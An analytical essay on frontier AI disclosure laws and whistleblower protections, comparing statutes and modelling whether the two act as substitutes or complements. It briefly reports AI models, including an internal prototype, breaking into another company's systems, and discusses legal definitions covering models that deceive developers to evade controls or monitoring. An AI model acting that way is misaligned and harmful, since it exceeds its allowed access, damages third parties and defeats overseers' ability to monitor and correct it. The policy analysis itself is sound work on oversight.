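# Mandated Transparency and Whistleblowing at Frontier AI Companies: Substitutes or Complements

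## What frontier AI companies must disclose, and how insiders disclose the rest

Mandated transparency means that the law requires artificial intelligence (AI) developers to publish or file information about their models, risks and incidents. Whistleblowing means that a current or former worker passes on what they know to expose wrongdoing or danger. California covered both in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have modelled laws on it that take effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union has had comparable duties under its AI Act since August 2025. Whether these duties reduce the need for whistleblowing depends on what companies must disclose, to whom and how soon.

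Lawmakers in all these places chose to require disclosure rather than set detailed rules for how to build a model. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, argues that disclosure is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. California's bill also became weaker before it passed. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill's authors made concessions to opponents by dropping independent audits that would have begun in 2030, raising the revenue threshold for the stricter duties from $100 million to $500 million, and removing a power of the Attorney General to adjust the law by regulation.

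### Frontier developers and what outsiders can see

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many different tasks, such as the models behind general-purpose chatbots. *California SB 53* (2025), as archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or a hundred trillion trillion additions and multiplications. The count includes the original training run, later fine-tuning and other modifications. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or has begun to, so a company can become one well before it has a product to sell.

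Most of the law applies only to large frontier developers, those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic model report (including release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions), report critical safety incidents, and refrain from materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the clause on fines covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that failed to report an incident would face no penalty under it.

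Outsiders can examine only what these companies release. They can question a public chatbot, but not a model that is still in training or that the company keeps for its own research. The model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), the logs of what it did and the early test results are also on the company's own systems. The duty to publish a model report starts only when the developer deploys a model, which SB 53 defines as making it available to a third party, so a model that stays in house never triggers a public report. Giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can evaluate it does not count as deployment either.

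Models that a company does not plan to release can still affect the outside world. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of them was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. SB 53 did not cover the breach, according to Pho (2026), *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

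The law reached a handful of companies on its first day, and the public evidence doesn't allow a more precise count. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimated five to eight, but it also put the 10^26 threshold several orders of magnitude above any existing training run, which would mean that hardly any company qualified. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October 2025 that outside analysts thought a few models had already crossed the threshold. The Carnegie account is more plausible because METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the companies that these laws govern, in a comparison it updated in July 2026.

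SB 53 creates no register that would show how many developers it covers. New York's law requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement and the state to publish a list of those that have. California's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to recommend whether SB 53's definitions need updating. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report on carrying out SB 53 whose lead writer is Scott Singer, still listed which companies the policy should cover among the open design choices.

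### Catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents

Two definitions decide how much a company has to tell. The first, catastrophic risk, governs what it must assess and write about in advance. Under SB 53 this is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also be doing one of the following:

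- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Large-scale harm does not automatically meet the statute's definition. If a criminal gang used a model in a $2 billion theft and directed it at every step, the harm would pass the threshold, but the case would probably fall outside the definition because the model acted under human oversight. Harm that builds up across many small, unconnected events would probably fall outside it too. The statute also excludes risks from information already publicly accessible in similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially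 contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

The other definition, critical safety incident, governs what the company must report after the fact. It covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
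- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

SB 53 defines reportable incidents narrowly. If a thief copied the weights of the most capable model in the world, the company would have nothing to report under the law so long as nobody was hurt and no catastrophe followed. If a model escaped its test environment and damaged another firm's computers, that would not count as a loss of control, because the statute requires death or injury for that category. Deception of the developer is the only kind of incident that a company must report before any harm has occurred, and it carries the most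 conditions. The developer's own staff, using its own logs, are the first to judge whether the model deceived or merely disobeyed, whether the test was meant to elicit the behaviour, and whether the risk rose materially.

SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers has a slightly wider version of the list of critical safety incidents. It includes thefts of weights that cause only property damage, and the model need only be a foundation model. The chapter uses this list to define a covered employee, someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Protected staff may therefore be watching for more than their employer has to report.

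New York and Illinois adopted both definitions almost word for word. Europe uses a looser standard, "significant impact." METR's comparison describes it in terms of weapons of the same kinds, loss of control, cyber offence or harmful manipulation, and gives no casualty figure or dollar amount. The American definitions don't include manipulation.

### The duties in four regimes

Every regime centres on a safety framework, a document in which a developer explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk (SB 53 calls it a "frontier AI framework"). California requires the framework to cover ten subjects, including the capability thresholds at which the developer would regard a model as dangerous, the measures it would then take, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, its response to incidents, and the risks of using its own models internally. Developers choose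 what their frameworks say, but breaching them violates the law. The developer must review its framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

The model report accompanies each new or substantially modified model. In it, a large frontier developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow the framework. System cards, the long technical documents that AI companies already publish with new models, satisfy the duty if they contain this information.

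The table compares the regimes. The American columns follow the statutes: SB 53, the New York State Senate's text (2026) of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315. The Illinois fines, however, come from a summary by Carahsoft, which supplies technology to governments. The European column follows METR's summary of the AI Act and of the code of practice for general-purpose AI, except for the fine, which is in Article 101 of the Act.

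| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; enforceable from 2 August 2026 |
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California | More than 10^25 operations; the regulator can exempt or add models |
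| What the developer publishes | Safety framework; model report at deployment | Same, with a framework that describes its practices "in detail" | Same, plus a summary and redacted copy of a yearly audit | Summaries of framework and model report, only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| What it files without publishing | Incident reports; summaries of risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months | Same as California | Same as California | Full framework; full model report before the model enters the market; incident reports |
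| Who receives the filings | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incident reports also go to the Attorney General | European AI Office |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent danger | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
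| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European deadlines in the table come from the code, which is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety and security chapter. Meta has not, and must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. Signatories agree to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment within fifteen. Stolen weights count as a cybersecurity breach whether or not anyone was injured. A signatory could therefore have to report a theft to the EU within five days even if it would not have to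 report it to California as a critical safety incident.

The reporting deadlines also run from different events. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that one has. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test. A company that delays concluding that an incident occurred gains little under that test, but in California it could at least argue that it had not yet discovered one.

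Under the 24-hour rule, the company must report instead to an authority suited to the danger, such as the police or a public safety agency. The rule applies only to events that qualify as critical safety incidents, so an alarming near miss outside the four categories triggers no reporting deadline.

The required contents of the report also differ a good deal. In California, a developer must give the date of the event, the reason it qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. A developer that later learns more may amend the report but does not have to. Signatories of the European code must provide updates at least every four weeks until the matter is resolved, then a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of its resolution.

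The American states require developers to publish the framework and the model report online, where critics can compare them with what the company does, and collect fairly little confidentially. In Europe, the regulator gets the full documents and the public may get a summary. Incident reports are secret everywhere at first. All three states exempt them from public-records laws and promise anonymised annual summaries instead, starting in January 2027 in California, January 2028 in New York and January 2029 in Illinois. Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

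In Illinois, the state filing and whistleblower provisions begin in 2027 and the framework and audit duties in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The subsection on model reports sets no later start date, so on its face it applies from 2027. Those reports are supposed to summarise the risk assessments in the framework, which the state does not require until a year later.

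The three state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and bar large developers from misstating their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. In California, only the Attorney General can sue for fines. California's maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. The European cap is 3% of revenue, so it grows with the company.

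Sources disagree about who verifies these disclosures. *Trust but Verify* presents SB 53 as a division of labour in which companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the claims. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The statute's text supports this objection. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers submit, but nothing in the Act requires it to inspect a developer or audit a framework.

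Illinois went further than the other two states by requiring a yearly independent audit, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies as the law's distinguishing feature. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026. The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the published documents, and may not tie payment to the findings. METR reads the audit as procedural because it tests whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework, not whether the models are safe.

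New York's law took its final form on 27 March 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that brought its definitions into line with California's, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment also lets the new state office consider further reporting requirements by regulation, including information about what happened after an incident, so New York's requirements in the table could grow without a new statute. Similar bills are pending in Michigan and Massachusetts, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

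California's incident-reporting rules were unchanged since the legislature passed them, according to Counsel Stack's May 2026 copy of the state code. On 22 August, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked the state to add explicit duties to monitor models during training and evaluation. In September Newsom signed one law creating a framework for independent AI audits and another creating a state registry of auditors. As described in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, neither law adds to what SB 53 requires developers to disclose. On 18 November the state published broad recommendations for new AI safety legislation, which *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) describes as an attempt to close a gap in federal oversight. These are only proposals, so the duties and deadlines in the table do not reflect them.

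### How insiders disclose

The disclosures described so far come from the company itself. In insider disclosure, a current or former worker passes safety information to a manager, an authority, the press or the public. This includes much that isn't whistleblowing, such as an engineer telling her team leader that a test result looks wrong. It becomes whistleblowing when the purpose is to expose wrongdoing or danger.

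Most disclosures presumably go to a manager and no further. The next step is a formal internal channel, which SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to run and which must let covered employees report anonymously. The company must send the person who reported a monthly update on its investigation. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. Outside the company, covered employees can go to the state Attorney General or a federal authority. The Office of Emergency Services also takes incident reports from the public, but it can choose whether to review these, while it must review those from developers. In Europe, the AI Office has an online tool for whistleblowers. Workers can also go to the press or make a public statement under their own names, and these are the only routes that reach everyone at once.

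A protected disclosure is an insider disclosure for which the law forbids the employer to retaliate. Whether a disclosure is protected depends on who makes it, what it is about and who receives it. SB 53 protects covered employees who have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the Act. The protection applies only if they take the information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations. SB 53's list of recipients does not include journalists. Illinois law may protect disclosures to the press, since METR points out that one of its provisions names no permissible recipient. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provision,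 although METR's summary table gives it the same obligations as SB 53.

The term "leak" has no fixed legal meaning, but it usually describes information given to a reporter without the company's permission. Suppose a member of a risk team finds that a published model report leaves out a damaging test result. If she sends the evidence to the Attorney General, she has made a protected disclosure, and her employer may not enforce a confidentiality agreement to stop her. If she sends the same evidence to a newspaper, SB 53 does not protect her. The public would read about it in the newspaper but may never hear of the report to the Attorney General, because SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from the public-records law.

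## What "substitute" and "complement" mean here

Two measures are substitutes when each adds less if the other is in place, and complements when each adds more. Applying these definitions to mandated transparency and whistleblower protection requires comparing four versions of the same industry: one with neither measure, one with disclosure duties only, one with whistleblower protection only, and one with both. The comparison also needs an outcome to measure, such as the probability that the authorities learn of a hazard in time to act.

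V stands for that outcome. Protection adds V(protection only) − V(neither) without the duties and V(both) − V(duties only) with them. If protection adds less with the duties than without them, the two measures are substitutes. If it adds more, they are complements, and if it adds the same, they work independently. Measuring what the duties add gives the same answer, because both tests compare V(both) + V(neither) with V(duties only) + V(protection only).

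A substitute in this sense can still be worth having, just as a second smoke alarm is useful even though it adds less than the first. Whether transparency and whistleblowing are substitutes or complements can also depend on the outcome. For example, a confidential report to California's Attorney General may add a lot to what the state knows but nothing to what the public knows.

Nobody can observe all four versions for frontier AI. In California, the transparency duties and the AI-specific whistleblower protections took effect on the same day, so neither has operated there without the other. Simple models with made-up numbers can still show which facts about companies and insiders would make the two substitutes or complements.

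In the models below, w is the probability that an insider tells the authorities about a hazard that the company has kept from them. To keep the arithmetic simple, w is zero without legal protection and 0.2 with it. Real insiders sometimes speak without protection. In 2024, for example, several current and former employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter calling for a "right to warn" (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*). Strictly, protection should be credited only with the increase in w that it causes.

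### Independent detection

Suppose a company reports a hazard with probability d and, if it stays silent, an insider reports it with probability w. The authority misses the hazard only if neither reports it, so it learns of the hazard with probability 1 − (1 − d)(1 − w).

Let d be 0 without disclosure duties and 0.8 with them. The authority then learns of 0% of hazards with neither measure, 20% with protection only, 80% with duties only and 84% with both. Protection adds 20 percentage points without duties and 4 with them, so the measures are substitutes. The insider's contribution, w(1 − d), shrinks as companies report more, and would be 1 percentage point if they reported 95% of hazards.

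Those four percentage points are a fifth of what the company leaves out, so insiders reduce the number of hazards the authority misses from 20 in 100 to 16. The missing hazards may be worse than average, since a company has most reason to hide its most serious problems. If the hidden 20% of hazards account for half of all the harm, insiders who expose a fifth of them would uncover 10% of the harm, compared with 20% in an industry without transparency duties. Weighting by severity narrows the gap a good deal, but the measures remain substitutes.

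Insiders may also be better or worse at catching the hazards that a company doesn't report. They can't report a hazard that the company missed because nobody inside noticed it. Deliberate concealment, though, usually requires several people to know about the hazard, and any of them could report it. Even so, if companies report 80% of hazards, insiders who exposed all the rest would add 0.20, the same as ordinary insiders add when there are no duties. Better whistleblowing therefore cannot make the two measures complements as long as the company's reporting rate stays at 80% whatever insiders do.

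The weak point of this model is the fixed reporting rate, because a company that expects its staff to talk has a reason to report first.

### Deterrence

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, modeled when someone who has done harm will report it. A person who reports pays a penalty r for sure. A person who stays silent faces an examination with probability p and, if the examiners find the harm, pays a larger penalty s. Someone who cares only about the expected penalty reports if r is no more than p times s.

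The same reasoning applies to a frontier developer deciding whether to report an incident. Suppose that the company gains g from concealing it, that only one insider might expose it, with probability w, and that exposure brings a fine F. The company conceals the incident when g is greater than w × F. With SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million and w = 0.2, the expected fine is $200,000, so a company that would gain $150,000 from concealment reports the incident. If w were zero, the same company would conceal it.

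The table applies the four-world test to companies that gain different amounts from silence. Each entry is the probability that the authority learns of the incident, assuming that no company reports unless the law requires it and that a company with nothing to gain from silence obeys the law.

| Gain from concealment | Neither measure | Duties only | Protection only | Both | Relation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
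| None | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 1 | Substitutes |
| $150,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 1 | Complements |
| $10 million | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Independent |

For the company with $150,000 at stake, protection adds 0.20 without the duties and 1 with them. Most of the gain with the duties comes from the company, which now reports in every case, including those in which no insider would have spoken. In this example, the company changes its behaviour only once w rises above 0.15, and raising w from 0.2 to 0.3 has no further effect.

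If the company gains $10 million by concealing, no value of w will deter it, because even certain exposure costs only $1 million. Protection still gives the authority a 20% chance of hearing from an insider, but it doesn't change what the company reports. A gain of that size is plausible if disclosure would delay a major release, since a company at SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million a year takes in nearly $10 million a week. At w = 0.2, exposure would have to cost the company more than $50 million to make concealment unprofitable. Lost customers or a political backlash could cost that much, but only if the public found out, and the disclosures that SB 53 protects go to officials and colleagues.

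The complementarity also depends on the absence of other ways to catch the company. Suppose outsiders have a 30% chance of discovering the incident without help from employees. The expected fine is then already $300,000, so the company that would gain $150,000 by hiding the incident reports it even without whistleblower protection. The chance of outside discovery varies with the type of incident. A model that breaks into another firm's computers leaves a victim who may notice, while a test result omitted from a model report has no such victim. The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 are another way to detect violations, so insiders could add less to deterrence there. SB 53 doesn't require audits, so detection under it depends more on employees.

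In Kaplow and Shavell's model, an authority pays for each examination it uses to detect violations, and there are no whistleblowers. They asked how much detection a government should buy. Self-reporting replaces some of this detection and saves money, because the authority doesn't need to examine people who have already confessed. They showed that for any enforcement scheme without self-reporting, there is one with self-reporting that produces the same behaviour at lower cost.

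But self-reports can't replace all examinations. If the probability of examination fell to zero, an offender who stayed silent would face no penalty, and nobody would pay anything to confess. Kaplow and Shavell proved that the best scheme with self-reporting always includes some detection, whereas the best scheme without self-reporting can include none if examinations cost enough.

Whether self-reporting raises or lowers the optimal probability of detection depends on the model's parameters, including how harmful the act is. Suppose offenders' benefits from the act are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the maximum penalty is 1 and an examination costs 0.1. Under Kaplow and Shavell's formulas, self-reporting raises the optimal detection probability from 0.30 to 0.33 if the act does harm of 0.4, but lowers it from 0.70 to 0.67 if the harm is 0.8.

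Under California's scheme, unlike theirs, a company pays no penalty for filing an incident report and faces only whatever scrutiny follows. Making that scrutiny less burdensome or rewarding disclosure would lead a company to report more even if its staff never spoke. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers who contribute safety information to a shared system receive other developers' information in return. If access to that information were worth more than $150,000 to the company in the example, it would report even at w = 0, and the deterrent effect of insiders would be redundant.

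False tips weaken deterrence. *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (Givati, 2015) models an employee who may report a violation that never happened, and whose report may succeed. As that risk grows, an employer gains less from obeying the law, because it may be punished anyway. Suppose a company that has reported everything still has a 10% chance of a $1 million fine because of a false tip, and concealment raises the chance to 20%. Concealment then adds only $100,000 to its expected fines, so a company that gains $150,000 by hiding an incident goes back to hiding it.

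Givati mainly compares whistleblowers with police or investigators. Employees usually know about a violation already, while investigators must spend money to find out, and a reward only moves money from one person to another. He concludes that rewarding whistleblowers is better than employing investigators when the risk of false reports is small. SB 53 pays no rewards, so employees have little financial reason to invent a violation. It also creates no inspectorate, so employees do much of the work that examiners do in Kaplow and Shavell's theory.

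### When the duty gives insiders something to report

Both models so far treat w as unaffected by the disclosure duties, which is unrealistic under Californian law. The state's general whistleblower statute covers only reports of violations, and an AI company could do many alarming things without breaking the law. Before SB 53 passed, Bommasani and colleagues gave the example of a company that releases a model without following the protocol in its own safety policy. Even if the release were dangerous, an employee who reported it to the state might have had no protection.

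SB 53 made breaking such promises illegal for large frontier developers. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research organisation LawAI, lists the violations that any employee may now report with protection, whether or not they work on safety. These range from late incident reports to misleading statements about risk. LawAI says this is the first time employees have been able to correct their employer's safety claims in this way, although they can only take the corrections to the authorities.

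Suppose whistleblower protection gives insiders only a 2% chance of exposing a hidden hazard when companies have no disclosure duties, because few hazards involve a breach of law. Disclosure duties make hiding the hazard a violation, which raises the chance to 20%. If companies report half of all hazards under the duties, insiders expose another 0.5 × 20% = 10% of all hazards, compared with 2% without the duties. The measures are therefore complements, even though company reports leave insiders half as many hazards to find.

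If companies report 80% of hazards, insiders add 0.04, which is still more than 0.02. If companies report 95%, insiders add only 0.01, and the measures are substitutes again. The break-even point is 90%. In general, the measures are complements only if the duties multiply w by more than 1/(1 − d), so the duties have to raise w much more when most companies obey them than when many ignore them.

The increase in w is probably smaller for covered employees, because SB 53 also protects their reports of catastrophic risk when the company has broken no rule. Even without disclosure duties, the law's protection would therefore have given them something to report, though only dangers that meet the high threshold for catastrophic risk. An engineer outside that group would have had only the general statute.

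An employee also needs some reason to believe that a violation has happened. Because incident reports are confidential, an employee may know about an incident but not whether the company reported it to the state. LawAI argues that SB 53 gives companies an incentive to tell employees when they have filed a report, since employees who know this have less reason to send their own to the Attorney General. If a company says nothing, its employees might then suspect that it hasn't filed.

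### Why insiders speak, and what stops them

A single value for w leaves out differences in why employees report wrongdoing. Heyes and Kapur (2009) compared theories of these motives in *An economic model of whistle-blower policy*. Givati lists the three motives in their model as clearing one's conscience, improving social welfare and imposing a cost on the employer. Heyes and Kapur found that the best policy depends on the motive, but that in general it involves neither the highest possible penalties nor routine investigation of every complaint, even when investigation costs nothing.

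Employees' motives affect whether a disclosure duty raises or lowers w. An employee who wants to punish the company has more reason to report once a fine is available. One who wants to protect the public might see less need to report after learning that the company has already told the state, or if she thinks the state would do nothing with her report. One who wants a clear conscience may report whether or not it has any effect. The duty could therefore raise w in one company and lower it in another. No study has measured which motive is most common among employees at AI companies, so the value of 0.2 is only an illustration.

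Fear of retaliation limits all of these motives. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014), a working paper later retitled *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, studies a boss who can credibly threaten to punish a whistleblower if the authorities intervene. If the authorities act on every tip and never without one, the boss can infer from an intervention that someone has talked. Making enforcement more responsive to tips then strengthens the threat, and at some point employees stop sending tips.

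Their remedy is to weaken the link between complaints and investigations. Suppose insiders complain about 20% of companies. If the authority investigates only those companies, any company under investigation knows that someone complained. If the authority also investigates a quarter of the companies that nobody complained about, the chance that a given investigation began with a complaint falls to 50%. Chassang and Padró i Miquel recommend first getting people to complain and then increasing enforcement without making it any more revealing. The authority could begin by investigating half of the complaints and one in eight of the other companies, and later double both rates. The chance that a given investigation began with a complaint would be 50% at both stages.

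Disclosure duties could provide this kind of cover, which would be another way for them to raise w. If officials regularly questioned developers about their quarterly risk summaries, a pointed question about one model would not reveal that an employee had talked. SB 53 does not require officials to ask about the summaries, so the benefit depends on how the state uses them.

A reward for outside whistleblowing can support internal reporting or displace it, depending on the reward's size. Iwasaki (2025) distinguishes reports to managers, which can prevent wrongdoing by removing the opportunity for it, from reports to outsiders, which deter it through the threat of sanctions. In Iwasaki's model, raising the reward for outside whistleblowing makes internal reporting more likely up to a point and less likely beyond it. A law could therefore strengthen an internal channel when first passed and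 undermine it after an amendment that raised the reward.

### A model with both measures

Most of this economics research studies self-reporting and whistleblowing separately. Banerjee, Hu and Kim (2024), in *Leaks, disclosures and internal communication*, combine mandatory disclosure and whistleblower incentives in one corporate finance model. A manager decides how much of a firm's cash to invest in a project and how much to divert for his own benefit. The firm must publish an imperfect signal of how the project is going. The manager also sends a private message to an employee, which he can inflate at a cost to himself, and the employee can leak an imperfect version of it to investors. A larger whistleblower bounty makes her put more effort into the leak, which makes it more accurate.

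The manager's pay depends on the share price, so he diverts less cash when investors have better information. Investors put some weight on the public disclosure and some on the leak. A better disclosure reduces the weight they put on the leak, and a larger bounty reduces the weight they put on the disclosure. The fraction of cash the manager invests is the sum of the two weights.

The four-world test can be run on the equations with all the parameters set to 1, as in the baseline for the paper's charts. The manager invests nothing if investors have neither source, 50% of the cash with mandatory disclosure only, 45% with leaks only and 66% with both. Leaks add 45 percentage points without mandatory disclosure and 16 with it, so on this measure the two are substitutes. Much as in independent detection, this is because investors get from each source part of the information they would have got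 from the other.

When the manager can also inflate the public disclosure, whistleblowing acts partly as a complement by making the required disclosure more accurate. The manager inflates the disclosure more when investors rely on it more, and leaks make them rely on it less. At the same baseline values, adding leaks reduces his inflation of the disclosure by about 13%. But leaks still add much less to investment when the disclosure exists than when it doesn't (11 percentage points compared with 45).

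Banerjee and colleagues conclude that better mandatory disclosure, or closer scrutiny of it, may be preferable to stronger whistleblower incentives. In their model, when leaks matter more to investors, the manager inflates his private messages to the employee more, so the employee works from worse information. In a firm where the employee's information matters enough, raising the whistleblower bounty increases the firm's value at first but eventually reduces it. Better disclosure does not have this side effect in the model.

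A similar problem could arise at an AI developer, where a risk team that gets guarded or flattering accounts of an AI model's behaviour will assess it badly. But the economic model fits the Californian law imperfectly. In the economic model, the employee leaks to the market and the share price disciplines the company, while SB 53 protects reports to officials and colleagues. The problem in the economic model is also caused by a bounty, which California doesn't offer. The conclusion that disclosure is preferable is therefore more relevant to a proposal to pay AI whistleblowers than to a law that only forbids retaliation.

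### Who holds which view

Nobody involved in writing the Californian law seems to have framed the question in terms of four worlds. The law draws on the California Report, whose sixth principle names whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public-facing information sharing as key instruments for increasing transparency. According to the report, protections for whistleblowers and outside evaluators can increase transparency "above and beyond" what developers disclose. So insiders add something to disclosure, but they could add more or less than they would without it. All three models are consistent with the report's claim, except where the company already reports everything.

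Elsewhere Bommasani and colleagues come closer to complementarity. They say that transparency is often insufficient by itself and needs verification, and they count whistleblower protection among the things that reinforce the "verify" half of "trust but verify". A company's claims are more credible if someone can contradict them. They also call their principles a package, although they take no position on any particular bill. They expect whistleblowing to be rare, since they say that most information about developers' practices comes from the developers themselves and that insiders disclose under "exceptional circumstances". But a rarely used channel can still matter a great deal if fear of it keeps a company's disclosures accurate.

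The legislature included a shortened version of the principle in SB 53. In AGORA's copy of the Act, finding (h) lists whistleblower protections and public-facing information sharing as key instruments to increase transparency. It omits third-party evaluations, the other instrument in the report's list. The finding gives the two measures a common purpose, and measures with a common purpose can be substitutes.

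LawAI makes the clearest case for complements. It calls the whistleblower provisions an enforcement mechanism for the transparency requirements, arguing that they deter violations and that the requirements create violations for employees to report. But LawAI doubts that the Office of Emergency Services has clear powers to make a company change its behaviour, and it thinks that both that office and the Attorney General need more technical expertise. In the deterrence model, a report that officials can't understand or act on never leads to a fine, so it lowers the company's expected cost as much as the employee's silence would. If officials followed up only half of the reports, the expected fine in the example would fall from $200,000 to $100,000, and the company with $150,000 to gain would conceal.

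Americans for Responsible Innovation describes the same dependence as a defect, objecting that enforcement of SB 53 will have to rely on tips and press reports. Both sides agree about how the law works but differ on whether a state should accept a transparency law that relies so heavily on employees.

Whether lawmakers trade one measure for the other is a political question that the four-world test doesn't cover. Legislators might drop whistleblower protection to win enough votes for disclosure duties, or offer companies lighter duties in exchange for stronger protection. They can make these trades as easily with complements as with substitutes, but the losses differ. For the company with $150,000 to gain from concealment, duties without protection achieve nothing, so dropping protection to save the duties would also remove the duties' effect on that company. If a company would have complied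 anyway, the state would lose almost nothing from the same bargain.

New York's RAISE Act shows why a statute's contents are poor evidence of how the two measures interact. The Act has no whistleblower provision, but LawAI points out that New York's general whistleblower law is already broader than California's. It covers contractors as well as employees, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even when nobody has broken the law. Legislators could therefore have left whistleblowers out of the Act without deciding that disclosure makes whistleblowing less necessary, because the state would still have both measures.

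## The case that required disclosure makes whistleblowers less necessary

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). One reason they gave for insiders to speak out depended on a gap in the law. "So long as there is no effective government oversight of these corporations," they wrote, current and former employees are among the few people able to hold the companies to account in public. They also complained that AI companies had "only weak obligations" to share safety information with governments and none to share it with civil society.

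SB 53 and the laws that followed it partly close that gap by requiring large developers to publish frameworks and model reports and to file incident reports with the state. By the letter's reasoning, employees should matter less than they did in 2024. But the signatories made no prediction about a world with effective oversight, and employees could no longer be among "the few" yet still know things that nobody else does. One signatory, William Saunders, asked a US Senate subcommittee for both legal protection for whistleblowers and mandated transparency, including third-party tests with shared results (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024).

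The signatories accepted that once a company had an adequate anonymous process for raising concerns with its board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, employees should use that process before going public. This would change who hears the concerns first, but it would still rely on employees to report them.

The full argument for substitution has four premises:

- The required documents contain most of what a worried employee would reveal.
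- A company can give a fuller account than one employee, because it holds the logs and can question everyone involved.
- Outsiders can check the documents against one another and against the company's conduct.
- Insiders pay heavily for speaking, so a safety system should not depend on their willingness to do it.

Adding outside readers to the independent-detection model strengthens the case that disclosure makes whistleblowers less necessary. In the earlier example, companies reported 80% of hazards and insiders exposed a fifth of the rest, which added 4 percentage points. If outside readers catch half of what the companies leave out, only 10% of hazards remain hidden, and the same insiders add 2 points. A legislator might reasonably ask whether 2 points justify a reporting channel that can end the careers of people who use it.

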